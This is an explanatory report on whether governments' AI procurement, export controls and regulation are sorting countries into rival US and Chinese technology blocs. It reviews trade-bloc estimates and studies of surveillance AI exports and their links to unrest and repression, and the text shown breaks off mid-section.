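# How AI governance choices sort countries into rival technology blocs

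## What is an AI bloc, and how could governance choices create one?

AI governance consists of the laws, purchases and policies that governments use to steer how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of it is domestic, but three kinds of choice also affect other countries. Governments buy AI systems, such as camera networks for their capitals or cloud computing for their ministries, often from foreign companies. They may withhold technology from other countries, as the United States does when it restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. They also set rules that foreign suppliers must meet before selling in their markets.

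An AI bloc is a group of countries that trade AI technology, share rules and cooperate on AI markedly more with each other than with outsiders. Whether such blocs exist is disputed. The United States leads one AI partnership, Pax Silica, while another, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is based in Shanghai, and commentators often speak of a second Cold War. But the rivalry combines competition with mutual dependence, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), and there was far less mutual dependence in the original Cold War. Many countries also hedge by keeping technology ties with both the United States and China to avoid depending on either, and a country that joins a partnership but still buys from everyone is not part of a bloc.

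### The AI stack and the rules around it

The AI stack is the set of layers an AI service needs: chips, data centers, cloud services, models and applications. A country can combine layers from different countries' suppliers. For example, a hospital's diagnostic program might run a Chinese model on American chips in a third country's data center. This is one reason it can be hard to say which bloc a buyer belongs to.

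Dependence on a single supplier varies by layer of the AI supply chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500; US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The use of leading models scored about 1,150 and cloud platforms 1,410. Scores are much higher further up the supply chain, at 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, 8,100 for advanced chip packaging and 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only one company makes. The low scores for models and cloud are based on firms, however, and a dozen firms may be based in only two countries. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most capable AI, and all fifty of the top-ranked models come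 from one or the other, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

Chips and models are dual-use technology, meaning they have both civilian and military or repressive uses. Governments restrict trade in such technology through export controls, which forbid sending listed items to certain destinations, users or uses without an export license. Officials can refuse a license or attach conditions to it. The United States also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a license. Controls fail in two main ways. An approved buyer may pass the goods on to a forbidden one, which is called diversion, or a customer may rent controlled chips in a data center abroad and use them over a network, which is called remote access. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are even harder to restrict.

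Much of the argument about what countries buy concerns surveillance AI, which identifies people, tracks them or predicts their behavior, mainly through facial recognition and the city camera systems built on it. A recurring question is whether purchases vary with regime type, which is a country's place on a published index that runs from autocracy through weak democracy to strong democracy. The key term for regulation is regulatory divergence, which means differences between countries' AI laws that force a supplier to change its product or procedures from one market to the next.

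### The sorting hypothesis

According to the sorting hypothesis, AI governance choices push countries into blocs by making them dependent on particular suppliers. Dependence makes it harder for a country to switch suppliers. This difficulty then fixes the country's political alignment, because it has more to lose from a quarrel with its current supplier's government.

A city might install a foreign company's cameras and the software that analyzes the footage. Five years later, its police would know that software, its archives would be in the company's format, and the company would hold the maintenance contract. A rival's cameras may be cheaper, but switching would mean paying for new equipment, retraining and data conversion all at once. The national government would then have a reason to stay on good terms with the company's home state. Withholding technology can also create dependence,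 since a country that cannot get American chips has to build on whatever it can get. Regulation can do the same when complying with one market's rules makes a product harder to sell in another.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that foreign trade creates relationships of dependence and influence between nations. *Geopolitics and the World Trading System* (Mattoo, Ruta and Staiger, 2025) returns to this point. In Akimitsu's summary of the argument, a powerful country can direct its trade to weaker ones until they rely on it, and later use that reliance for political ends. AI might create a similar dependence, because almost every state outside the United States and China gets access to the most capable AI through cloud services and programming interfaces. *Sovereign by necessity?* suggests that such states may have to limit technology cooperation with China, make security commitments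 or align their procurement in exchange for continued service. This prediction about what suppliers could ask makes it plausible that dependence would lead countries to take sides, but it does not show that any country has done so.

The middle link also has a weak point. A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever the developer's government decides. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) proposes that openness may reduce dependence on foreign-controlled technology. However, the country still needs chips to run the model.

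### How control of a hub becomes leverage

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how the shape of economic networks can turn commercial ties into political power. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to the best-connected members, partly because a service is worth more when many others use it. Over time, a few hubs carry most of the traffic. These hubs are hard to leave because a challenger has to persuade many users to move together.

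Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. A group of European and US banks built it in the 1970s to replace telegrams and telex. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The founders wanted efficiency and created a tool of coercion as a by-product.

States can exploit a hub by gathering information from the flows that pass through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or by cutting others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can compel its operators to act. The second condition is important to their argument. In payments, the United States and its allies could together monitor flows and exclude others. On the internet, the US government could collect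 vast amounts of data from American companies but had no legal means of ordering them to shut other countries out.

The obvious chokepoints for AI are in hardware. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a chokepoint requires a near monopoly, not just market leadership. US chip controls, for example, work through Nvidia, which has more than 85% of the market for AI chips. China has a comparable position in rare earths, of which it refines roughly 90%. It introduced licensing for exports of gallium and germanium in July 2023 and tightened controls on certain rare earths in October 2025 (Airaudo, de Soyres and colleagues, *Understanding Trade Fragmentation*, 2025).

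Some markets, such as oil, have no hub to seize because, as Farrell and Newman point out, there are so many sellers that no single point controls the trade. They also expected targets to respond. When the United States moved to exclude the Chinese telecommunications firm ZTE from global supply chains, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. This suggests a second route to blocs, almost the reverse of the sorting hypothesis, in which countries form separate networks to escape dependence. Under the sorting hypothesis, a country that has just seen a supplier cut off another customer would stay close to that supplier, whereas under the second route it would look for alternatives.

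### Rival explanations

Two countries may buy the same AI and vote the same way at the United Nations because of an alliance that predates AI. Japan, for example, hosted American troops for decades before it bought any AI chips. To show that AI caused an alignment, a researcher would need to find that a country's politics shifted after a purchase, and shifted more than the politics of similar countries that bought elsewhere.

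Price and financing may explain a purchase just as well. A government might choose a Chinese system because it costs less or comes with a loan, and drop it when a better offer arrives. The key evidence is what buyers do when their contracts end. Geography is a third possible explanation. States trade more when they are larger and closer together, and the effect of distance between two states depends on how far each is from its other potential partners. *A Linear Model of Geopolitics* (2026) derives this pattern formally. Neighbors may therefore share a supplier simply because they are close together.

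*Playing with Blocs* (Bonadio, Huo and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against price as a general explanation. It used an economic model to estimate how recent changes in trade costs had affected incomes, and found that the median country that moved toward the US bloc would have been better off moving toward the China bloc, and vice versa. Trade in general has evidently not followed economic advantage alone, but the model can't be used to determine whether old loyalties or new dependence was the reason.

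### Measuring a bloc

Economists look for blocs with a gravity regression, so called because its simplest form resembles Newton's law:

trade between two countries = constant × (size of first economy × size of second economy) ÷ distance

Researchers estimate from the data how strongly countries' size and distance from each other affect trade. They then add a term for pairs of countries in different blocs. If these pairs trade less than their size and distance predict, the coefficient on that term is negative.

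The coefficient is on a logarithmic scale and needs converting to a percentage. If the coefficient is -0.13, exp(-0.13) is 0.88, so flows between the blocs are 12% lower than they would otherwise be. Trade between blocs can still grow despite this shortfall. If trade within blocs grew from 100 to 120, trade between blocs that also started at 100 would grow to about 105, roughly 12% below 120.

The best-known application is *Changing Global Linkages* (Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues, 2024), which sorts countries by their votes in the UN General Assembly in 2021. The quarter of countries that voted most like the United States form one bloc, the quarter that voted most like China form the other, and the rest count as nonaligned. The paper then compares flows before and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in early 2022. Its strictest version replaces direct measures of size and distance with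 constants. A constant for each pair of countries absorbs distance, shared language and any other tie that does not change over time, and a constant for each country in each calendar quarter absorbs growth and other national shocks. These controls rule out geography and the fixed part of old alliances as explanations, but not alliances that tightened after 2022.

Trade between blocs was 11.4% lower than trade within them (a coefficient of -0.1212), and the number of announced foreign direct investment projects was 12.3% lower (-0.1309). Both estimates are imprecise. The standard errors imply a 95% range for the trade shortfall from just under 1% to about 21%, and the range for investment includes zero. The same method gives a 67% shortfall in trade between East and West during the Cold War. Nonaligned countries' trade was 37% below trade within blocs in that era, but has roughly kept pace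 with it since 2022. Some of these countries act as "connectors", importing more from China while exporting more to the United States.

The investment figure depends heavily on the specification. An earlier draft that Gopinath posted in April 2024 put it at roughly 20%, and *Connector Economies in a Fragmenting World* (2025) puts it at 30%. The final version of *Changing Global Linkages* also gives 30% if the country-by-quarter constants are left out. In a follow-up on investment by sector, Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues (2025) found that producers facing trade restrictions had moved to third countries whose exports met fewer barriers, so part of the investment that leaves one bloc goes to countries between the blocs.

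Later work by Airaudo and colleagues replaced the two blocs with the full range of voting distance among 45 countries. They found that trade in high-technology goods was more sensitive to political distance than trade in low-technology goods, the opposite of what an earlier two-bloc analysis had suggested. China did not fit the pattern, because its exports to politically distant markets kept growing while its imports from them fell.

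Baldwin (2026), in *2025 Trade*, doubts that UN votes measure alignment. In one widely used classification, Britain is not a US ally, Japan is a US enemy and China's only ally is Egypt. Baldwin interprets the changes in trade in 2025 as rerouting. China's sales to the United States fell by 0.8 percentage points of world trade, while US imports from the rest of the world rose by 0.6 points and China's exports to the rest of the world rose by 0.5 points. The objection to voting data is fair, but it does not refute the earlier estimate. When Gopinath and colleagues replaced the votes with a hand-picked list, with the United States, Europe, Canada, Australia and New Zealand on one side and China, Russia and five smaller states on the other, the trade coefficient hardly changed, at -0.1194, though it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

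The split is small on any of these readings. According to a DHL report quoted in *Globalization healthier than the headlines* (Conversable Economist, 2026), only 4-6% of goods trade, new foreign investment and cross-border mergers shifted away from geopolitical rivals over the past decade.

### From trade in general to AI

None of these figures isolates AI. The trade data combine all goods and leave out cloud subscriptions and paid access to models, which don't pass through customs. The investment data count a car plant and a data center as one project each. The trade and investment series in *Changing Global Linkages* also end in the first half of 2024. Trade in AI hardware may well follow a different pattern from the total. McKinsey Global Institute's *Geopolitics and the geometry of global trade* (2026) estimates that semiconductors and data-center equipment made up a third of the growth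 in world trade in 2025, and a few Asian exporters supplied much of it. A bloc, as defined above, also involves shared rules and cooperation, which customs records don't cover.

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) measures whether countries are converging with the United States and China in AI research or diverging from them. Germany and the United Kingdom are moving toward the United States and away from China. Canada, France, Italy and Japan are integrating with both. India, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan are converging with China and diverging from the United States. This pattern is hard to explain as countries simply sorting into blocs or simply following their alliances, since South Korea is a treaty ally of the United States and Taiwan relies on it for arms.

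## Which countries buy surveillance AI, and from whom?

Trade statistics have no product code for artificial intelligence. When a city buys facial recognition cameras, customs officers record only cameras and servers. Researchers therefore work out who buys from whom using public sources such as company announcements, news reports and procurement documents.

### Buyers by regime type

The Carnegie Endowment (2019), a US think tank, published the AI Global Surveillance Index, an early worldwide count of governments using surveillance AI. Steven Feldstein, who compiled it, checked 176 countries for documented government use of facial recognition, "smart policing" software that analyzes data to solve or predict crimes, and "safe city" platforms that connect cameras and sensors across a city to a command center. At least 75 used one or more of these. Most of the evidence dated from 2017 to 2019.

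The index recorded AI surveillance in 51% of liberal democracies, 41% of electoral democracies, 41% of electoral autocracies and 37% of closed autocracies. Feldstein concluded that regime type predicts adoption poorly and that military spending predicts it better, since 40 of the 50 largest military spenders had the technology. Both patterns may partly reflect money, because liberal democracies tend to be rich and large military budgets tend to belong to large economies. The index gave limited use the same weight as extensive use.

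*AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) raised the count to 97 of 179 countries. Part of the increase may come from a new category, social media surveillance, but the older categories grew too. Public facial recognition, for example, rose from 64 countries to 78. *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2022) reports that 52 of the 97 countries were liberal or electoral democracies. The technology had also reached 44 of 67 "swing states", Feldstein's term for weak democracies and regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features.

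Chinese companies were the most widespread suppliers in the 2019 index, present in 63 countries, while US companies were present in 32. Huawei alone supplied 50 countries, compared with 14 for Japan's NEC and, among American firms, 11 for IBM, nine for Palantir and six for Cisco. The index covers only 75 countries with AI surveillance, so at least 20 of them must have had both Chinese and American suppliers.

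### A database of deals

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, uses a database of international deals from 2008 to 2021 to examine how much each supplier sold and whether autocracies prefer particular suppliers, neither of which a count of countries can show. The figures below come from the April 2025 version unless another version is named.

The economists started with the 1,300 sources in the Carnegie bibliography. Software extracted the text and identified the exporting country, importing country, company and year, and research assistants then checked each source. Only 313 described an AI trade deal. The team next searched the websites and press coverage of every company in the Carnegie report, which produced 15,351 more sources and brought the total to 1,377 deals. They then repeated the search for 2,878 surveillance AI companies listed in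 Capital IQ, a financial database, to avoid relying on Carnegie's selection of companies. The final count was 1,636 deals, in which 36 countries sold to 136.

China was the largest exporter of surveillance AI with 250 deals, and the United States was second with 215. The often-quoted totals of 238 and 211 cover only the 100 largest economies, a sample with 1,488 deals. In that sample, China sold to 83 countries and the United States to 57. Older drafts by Beraja and colleagues give different figures. The December 2022 draft lists 201 Chinese and 128 US deals in its introduction but 238 and 211 in its main text, and it lists 48 countries buying from the United States instead of 57.

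China accounted for 15% of all 1,636 deals and the United States for 13%, so companies from 34 other countries made more than 70% of them. Germany was the second-largest exporter of smart-city systems, with 124 deals to China's 158. With this many sellers, buyers of surveillance AI have more alternative suppliers than buyers of advanced chips do.

Counting deals is a crude measure, however, and the economists know the price of only about 5% of them. Among those, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for the rest, which suggests that Chinese deals were not unusually small or large. The database also includes sales to private companies, on the grounds that many are subcontractors to governments.

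### China's comparative advantage

China exports a lot of almost everything, so a large number of surveillance deals might not be unusual. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared surveillance AI with other frontier technologies. They took a list of ten from the OECD, including robotics, drones, genomics and space technology, and matched it to 16 product codes in UN trade data. The match is loose, since the codes also include steam turbines and radioactive materials.

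Their first regression estimates whether one country sells a given technology to another:

link = β₀ + β₁ × China + β₂ × AI + β₃ × (China × AI) + controls

"Link" is 1 if the exporter sells that technology to the importer and 0 otherwise. "China" marks Chinese exports and "AI" marks surveillance AI. The controls include the size of both economies and the distance between them. β₁ is the difference between China and other exporters in frontier technologies other than surveillance AI, and β₂ is the difference between surveillance AI and those technologies for exporters other than China. β₃ is how much larger China's lead is in surveillance AI than in the other technologies.

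The estimate of β₁ is close to zero (-0.026), so China was no more likely than other exporters to sell ordinary frontier technology after accounting for its size. The estimate of β₃, which measures China's advantage, is 0.474, or 47.4 percentage points. Its standard error is only 0.030, but that probably understates the uncertainty because the estimate rests on a single country. A better check is to estimate the same advantage for every other exporter. China's was the largest, and the United States came second, more than ten percentage points lower.

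Beraja and colleagues trace China's export advantage partly to demand at home. In earlier work, they found that Chinese companies with police contracts gained access to government data, such as street-camera footage, that they could use to train their software. Companies that won these contracts later became more likely to export. Government subsidies for AI probably helped too.

### Measuring political bias

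The study classified buyers by Polity score, which runs from -10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy. Countries scoring 7 or more count as mature democracies and the rest as autocracies or weak democracies. In places, however, the text gives the cutoff for the less democratic group as "below 6", which leaves a score of 6 unassigned. The share of countries in that group is 63% in the text but 52 out of 100 in the summary table. Because the main tests combine autocracies with weak democracies, they cannot show which of the two drives a result.

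The measure of political bias is the difference between two gaps. The first is how much more likely a seller is to supply surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The second is the same gap for other frontier technologies. Subtracting the second gap from the first removes any general tendency to trade with less democratic countries. The table shows the subtraction with the study's coefficients, in percentage points.

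| Seller | Gap for other frontier technologies | Gap for surveillance AI | Political bias | 95% range for the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | -0.4 | +21.8 | +22.2 | 2.0 to 42.4 |
| United States | -0.3 | -1.8 | -1.5 | -16.6 to 13.6 |
| All exporters | -3.8 | -0.5 | +3.3 | 1.9 to 4.7 |

China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy of similar economic size and distance. It had almost no such gap in other technologies. The gap is measured in percentage points because the outcome is either 0 or 1, although the April 2025 text calls it a 22% increase in probability and the December 2022 draft called it 0.22 standard deviations. In a single regression that included both China and the United States, the difference between their biases was 32.4 points, with a wide range of about 12 to 53.

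The row for all exporters helps reconcile the study with the Carnegie index. Beraja and colleagues report that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, but only relative to their other purchases. These countries buy less frontier technology in general than mature democracies do, but roughly keep pace with them in surveillance AI. In the raw figures, mature democracies bought more, averaging 18.2 deals each against 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. Regime type therefore seems to be related more to whom a government buys from than to whether it buys.

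Even that connection is weaker than talk of an authoritarian camp suggests. Of the 8.5 deals in the average autocracy or weak democracy, 2.2 were with Chinese companies, 0.8 with American ones and 5.5 with companies from elsewhere.

The versions also differ on how much of China's business goes to autocracies and weak democracies. In September 2023, Beraja and colleagues put the share at 44% of Chinese deals, against 24% of US deals, while the later text describes China's sales as nearly equally split. The summary table, which is the same in both versions, implies a Chinese share of about 60%. In that table, the 52 autocracies and weak democracies averaged 2.2 Chinese deals each, or about 114 in total, and the 48 mature democracies averaged 1.6, or about 77. The same calculation gives 27% for the United States. The table also implies totals of only about 190 Chinese and 160 US deals, well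 below the 238 and 211 in the text.

### Possible reasons for the tilt

American companies' restrictions on sales to repressive governments do not seem to explain the contrast with China. Of the 23 US companies in the database, IBM, Microsoft and Google had announced such restrictions, the earliest in 2018. Beraja and colleagues reran the analysis using only deals made before 2018. The Chinese bias was smaller, at 16.6 points, and no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. The US figure was -23.0 points, a clear tilt toward mature democracies. The full data show no such tilt, so American sales must have become less concentrated in mature democracies at about the time the restrictions appeared.

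Financing is another possible explanation. The Carnegie Endowment reported that soft loans often accompany Chinese offers, and that buyers such as Kenya, Laos and Uganda might not otherwise get the technology. But the trade study found no sign that Chinese aid explained the pattern across countries. Adding aid to the regression left the bias almost unchanged at 21.8 points, and countries that received more aid were not noticeably more likely to buy. Cheap credit could still have influenced particular contracts.

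Income may explain some of the apparent political bias toward Chinese surveillance AI, since autocracies and weak democracies tend to be poorer and may prefer cheaper equipment. The main regressions control for the total size of the buyer's economy but not for income per person, and a large poor country can have the same GDP as a small rich one. Beraja and colleagues also repeated the test with 167 other characteristics in place of regime type, one at a time. Countries with above-median GDP per person were 19 points less inclined toward Chinese surveillance AI, relative to other technologies, and those with above-median national income per person were 24 points less inclined. These effects are about as large as the effect of regime type. Because each characteristic was tested separately, the results don't show how much of the apparent political bias income explains.

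The study found that, among autocracies and weak democracies, those with less AI investment at home bought more from China. This fits the idea that countries without their own AI industry are most likely to become dependent on a foreign supplier.

### Purchases in years of unrest

If governments buy surveillance AI to control their opponents, purchases should rise when opposition does. Beraja and colleagues measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports worldwide, and found 18.4 million relevant events. Their broad definition of unrest includes threats, demands and expressions of disapproval as well as protests and violence.

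They then estimated whether autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater unrest. The model included constants for each country and each year to remove lasting differences between countries and worldwide trends. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a deal that year was 7.3 percentage points higher. With controls for national trends, trade and GDP, the estimate was between 9.4 and 9.7 points. The estimate without these controls falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level, and the others just reach it.

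Beraja and colleagues checked whether purchases were already rising before the unrest. Relative to the year before the unrest, the estimate for two years before was -2.5 points, indistinguishable from zero. Purchases were not clearly higher in the two years afterward either. They take this pattern as a sign that unrest causes purchases. However, the check for earlier trends uses a single coefficient, and annual data cannot show whether a contract signed in the same year as the protests came before or after them. Negotiations for a citywide system may also have begun much earlier.

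The same test showed no increase among mature democracies, and no increase in purchases of China's other frontier technologies by autocracies and weak democracies. Purchases of Chinese arms followed a similar pattern, but Chinese spending on infrastructure did not, so a general surge of Chinese attention to troubled countries is a less likely explanation.

The evidence for a contrast with the United States is much weaker. The economists wrote in a Taipei Times commentary that autocracies and weak democracies import surveillance AI from China, but not from the United States, during years of unrest. The study's coefficients for the United States, between 0.110 and 0.236, are larger than those for China but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The data therefore do not show that American sales rise with unrest or that they behave differently from Chinese sales.

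### The accompanying decline in elections

The economists also compared election quality in 2005–2007 with election quality around 2020. Their index, built from the NELDA dataset, combines questions about fairness, media bias, violence and election monitoring. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, election quality fell further in those that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in these purchases was associated with a fall of 0.556 in the index, which has a standard deviation of 0.7 across countries. With controls for total AI imports, unrest, trade and GDP, the estimated fall ranged from 0.526 to 0.704.

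Much of the decline was in the scores for peaceful elections and election monitoring. The score for fair elections, which covers such things as whether opposition parties can run, showed no clear change. Riots and protests after a vote lower the score for peaceful elections, so the index partly measures unrest, and the purchases were selected because they took place amid unrest. Controlling for total unrest reduces this problem but may not remove it. When the analysis covered only smart-city systems, the estimate fell to -0.206 and was indistinguishable from zero.

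American technology had a similar association with declining elections, at -0.671, though with a wider margin of error. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems saw no comparable decline. Beraja and colleagues suggest that governments seeking more control both import surveillance AI and weaken elections, but do not claim that the cameras damaged the elections. They also report that one of the 21 countries with above-median purchases from China during high unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. With so few cases, a handful of unusual countries could account for the difference.

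### What deal counts miss

Companies' choices about which projects to publicize shape both the Carnegie index and the trade study. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, from the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, argues that Huawei and IBM rank high in the index largely because they document their city projects well. It found that the index listed AnyVision, then the largest facial recognition company outside China, as a key company only in Israel, its home country. It also found that the index cited sources about ordinary cameras, including 2009 case studies from the Swedish manufacturer Axis. Feldstein removed several of these sources and replied that the index was meant to capture large-scale government use, not every camera on sale.

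The trade study began with the same bibliography but excluded about three quarters of the sources after checking them, and its wider search added companies that Carnegie had missed. Beraja and colleagues also considered whether American companies might hide embarrassing sales. They point to published announcements of deals with governments such as Kuwait's, and China's comparative advantage barely changed when they left out all US exports. These checks do not address uneven publicity among Chinese companies, which could affect the estimate of China's political bias.

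The trade study probably misses many of Hikvision's sales, because sales through shops and distributors seldom produce a press release. According to IPVM, Hikvision sold AI cameras as standard products in nearly every country, and an American online shop offered the facial recognition model that Hikvision deployed in Xinjiang. Hikvision and its Chinese rival Dahua made nearly 40% of the world's surveillance cameras, according to a figure Feldstein quoted in 2022. If many of their unannounced sales went to rich democracies, the study overstates how far Chinese exports tilt toward autocracies.

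A signed contract also doesn't mean that a system works. Feldstein's 2022 report describes a smart-city project in Kenya that had barely started after thirteen years. The 2019 Carnegie report quotes a Thai technology expert who heard from a government minister about an idea to track tourists in Phuket with wristbands, but who said the "smart city" there turned out to be free Wi-Fi and internet access for tourists. A database would count a failed project and a working one as one deal each, but only the working one is likely to make a police force dependent on its supplier.

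Government purchase records can avoid some of these problems because they show what the authorities decided to buy and from which companies, whether or not the seller advertised the contract. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) used purchase and corporate records to map surveillance supply chains in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Its data cover purchases inside China, but researchers could apply the method to any importing country that publishes its tenders.

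### Buying from several countries

Many buyers had not settled on one side by 2021, when the trade data end, and the data cannot show whether they have since. Saudi Arabia hired Huawei to build safe cities, bought facial recognition cameras from NEC and surveillance systems from the British arms company BAE, and used Google and Microsoft for cloud computing. The Carnegie Endowment found that repressive governments rarely relied on a single source. Democracies mixed suppliers too. Marseille chose the Chinese company ZTE for a network of about a thousand cameras. European and American companies also sold surveillance tools to China, and some of those tools reached an organization in Xinjiang.

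Dergacheva (2026), in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, focuses on authoritarian sellers and the danger that AI will let such regimes suppress any protest. Jili (2026), in *Why US Warnings About Chinese Technology Fall Short*, places Chinese products in a wider global market for intrusive technology and argues that most governments want to choose from both American and Chinese suppliers without aligning strictly with either country. Deal data up to 2021 support Jili's description of the market. China had a distinctive appeal to less democratic buyers, but even they made most of their deals with non-Chinese companies.

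## Does surveillance AI change how a country is ruled or whom it sides with?

Buying surveillance AI could strengthen repression at home and could tie the buyer to the seller's country. Critics of Chinese exports often make both claims together, but either can be true without the other. A police force might use cameras from five countries to break up protests without depending on any one of them. A city might depend entirely on one company to maintain its cameras even though no one monitors the footage.

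Both claims face a selection problem. Governments that are already becoming more repressive may be the ones that buy, so repression would rise after the purchase even if the equipment never worked. The link between Chinese surveillance purchases and declining elections has this weakness. Governments already on good terms with China may likewise be the ones that buy from it. To separate cause from selection, researchers need a factor that affects unrest or purchases but is unrelated to the government's plans.

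### Unrest and police purchases in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, used the weather for this purpose. They collected news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They matched the contracts to a list of 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies and found about 28,000 contracts with police forces and other public security agencies. They compared prefectures, the administrative level below provinces, quarter by quarter. Chinese censorship could distort the count of unrest, but their count was similar to one based on sources such as Radio Free Asia.

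Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were 0.20 standard deviations higher. Based on the study's summary figures, that means about 18 more events were followed by roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest, jumped in the following quarter and then fell back. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

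A local economic shock could still cause both protests and police spending, so the economists isolated the part of unrest that came from the weather. If people are protesting in several Chinese cities on the same day, a thunderstorm in one city may keep its residents at home. The economists used an algorithm to choose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, their combinations and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. When they used only this predicted unrest, the estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

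The larger figure needs some caution because the method splits the data at random and the published estimates use only one split. Across 100 splits, the median estimate was 0.241, close to the result without the weather. The direction of the effect seems secure, but its size is less certain.

### The effect on later protests

Comparing unrest in prefectures with more and less police AI would be misleading, because police buy AI where there is unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favors protest produced less of it where police already had more AI:

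unrest = β₁ × AI stock + β₂ × weather + β₃ × (weather × AI stock) + controls

"AI stock" is the number of police AI contracts accumulated up to the previous quarter, and "weather" is the unrest the weather model predicts. β₂ is the effect of favorable weather where the AI stock is average, and β₃ is how much that effect changes as the stock grows. All variables are in standard deviations.

Favorable weather raised unrest by 0.918 (β₂) in a prefecture with an average stock of surveillance AI, but by only 0.691 in one whose stock was one standard deviation larger, a reduction of about a quarter. The difference of -0.227 (β₃) falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. With the full set of controls, it is -0.266 and significant at that level.

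AI and cameras worked better together. The paper reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in the combined stock halved the effect of favorable weather, though its coefficients imply a reduction of about 60%. Cameras without facial recognition had no such effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had none either, which suggests that the result does not simply reflect a modern or well-run local government.

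In average weather, a larger stock of AI made almost no difference to unrest (the estimate of β₁ is -0.008). AI seems to have dampened surges of unrest without lowering its usual level. Unlike the weather, the stock of AI is not random, and prefectures that buy a lot of police AI may also have more informants or stricter censorship. The result held when the economists controlled for past police hiring, and they found no sign that ambitious local leaders explained it, but they could not measure every other tool of control.

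### The benefit to Chinese suppliers

Police contracts also helped the companies that won them. Beraja and colleagues classed a company's first government contract as politically motivated if a public security agency issued it after a quarter of above-median unrest. Within two years, companies with such a contract had released about 10.7 more software products than would otherwise be expected. About five of these were for commercial customers, 3.5 were for governments, and the rest had no clearly specified user.

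Winning any government contract might help a company, so the economists also compared these companies with others whose first contract came from a different public body in a place with similar unrest. The police contractors released 9.8 more products than the others. When the economists controlled for company size and contract value, the difference fell to 4.0 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They consider controlling for contract value too strict, because the money is one of the ways a contract helps. They found no sign that companies without contracts were harmed.

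The contractors were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies with contracts from other public bodies. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that only 1% of companies with politically motivated contracts exported between 2014 and 2021. The regression gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, which may explain the discrepancy.

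### From China to an importing country

The study describes a loop in which unrest leads the police to buy surveillance AI, the purchases limit unrest, and the contracts help suppliers develop better software for the police to buy. A country that imports the software gets only part of this loop because the gains in innovation go to the supplier, and the importer may even contribute to those gains. In 2018, Zimbabwe agreed to a national facial recognition program with the Chinese company CloudWalk. China Observers' *Surveillance Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics?* warns that the deal may give CloudWalk citizens' biometric data, which could help it improve how its software recognizes African faces.

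The effect on unrest may not carry over to other countries either. One contract in the Chinese data, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a facial recognition system covering at least 30 million people. China also has a national database of adult faces, and its police hired more desk staff as they bought AI. The safe-city platform that Uganda received from Huawei in 2015 had 20 cameras at ten points in the capital, Kampala. Since cameras alone did nothing to limit unrest in China, a country that has cameras but lacks a good database of faces, or staff to act on a match, should expect little effect. But a weak police force could gain more from its first working system than a capable force gains from adding another, so the effect elsewhere could also be larger than the Chinese estimate.

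Evidence from importing countries does not settle the matter. In March 2026, Britain's Institute of Development Studies published a report on 11 African countries. Its researchers found no real evidence that smart-city systems reduce crime, according to iAfrica. They also said that governments frequently turned the systems against opponents and activists, the South China Morning Post reports. Both findings can be true, because following a few known opponents is easier than identifying an unknown thief. But evidence that governments targeted opponents does not show that protest fell as a result.

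### Huawei projects and digital repression

Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism* describes how the political scientists Carter and Carter tested the effect across countries. They used data on 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion in total. Indonesia received the most, about $391 million, followed by Uzbekistan and Cameroon. The median project was worth $1.2 million.

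For each recipient, the researchers estimated how much digital repression there would have been without Huawei. They used generalized synthetic control, which identifies patterns over time in countries that received no projects. The method measures how closely the recipient followed those patterns in at least five years before its first project, then uses that match to predict repression in later years. The estimated effect is the difference between actual and predicted repression. The repression data came from V-Dem, which has country experts score political conditions.

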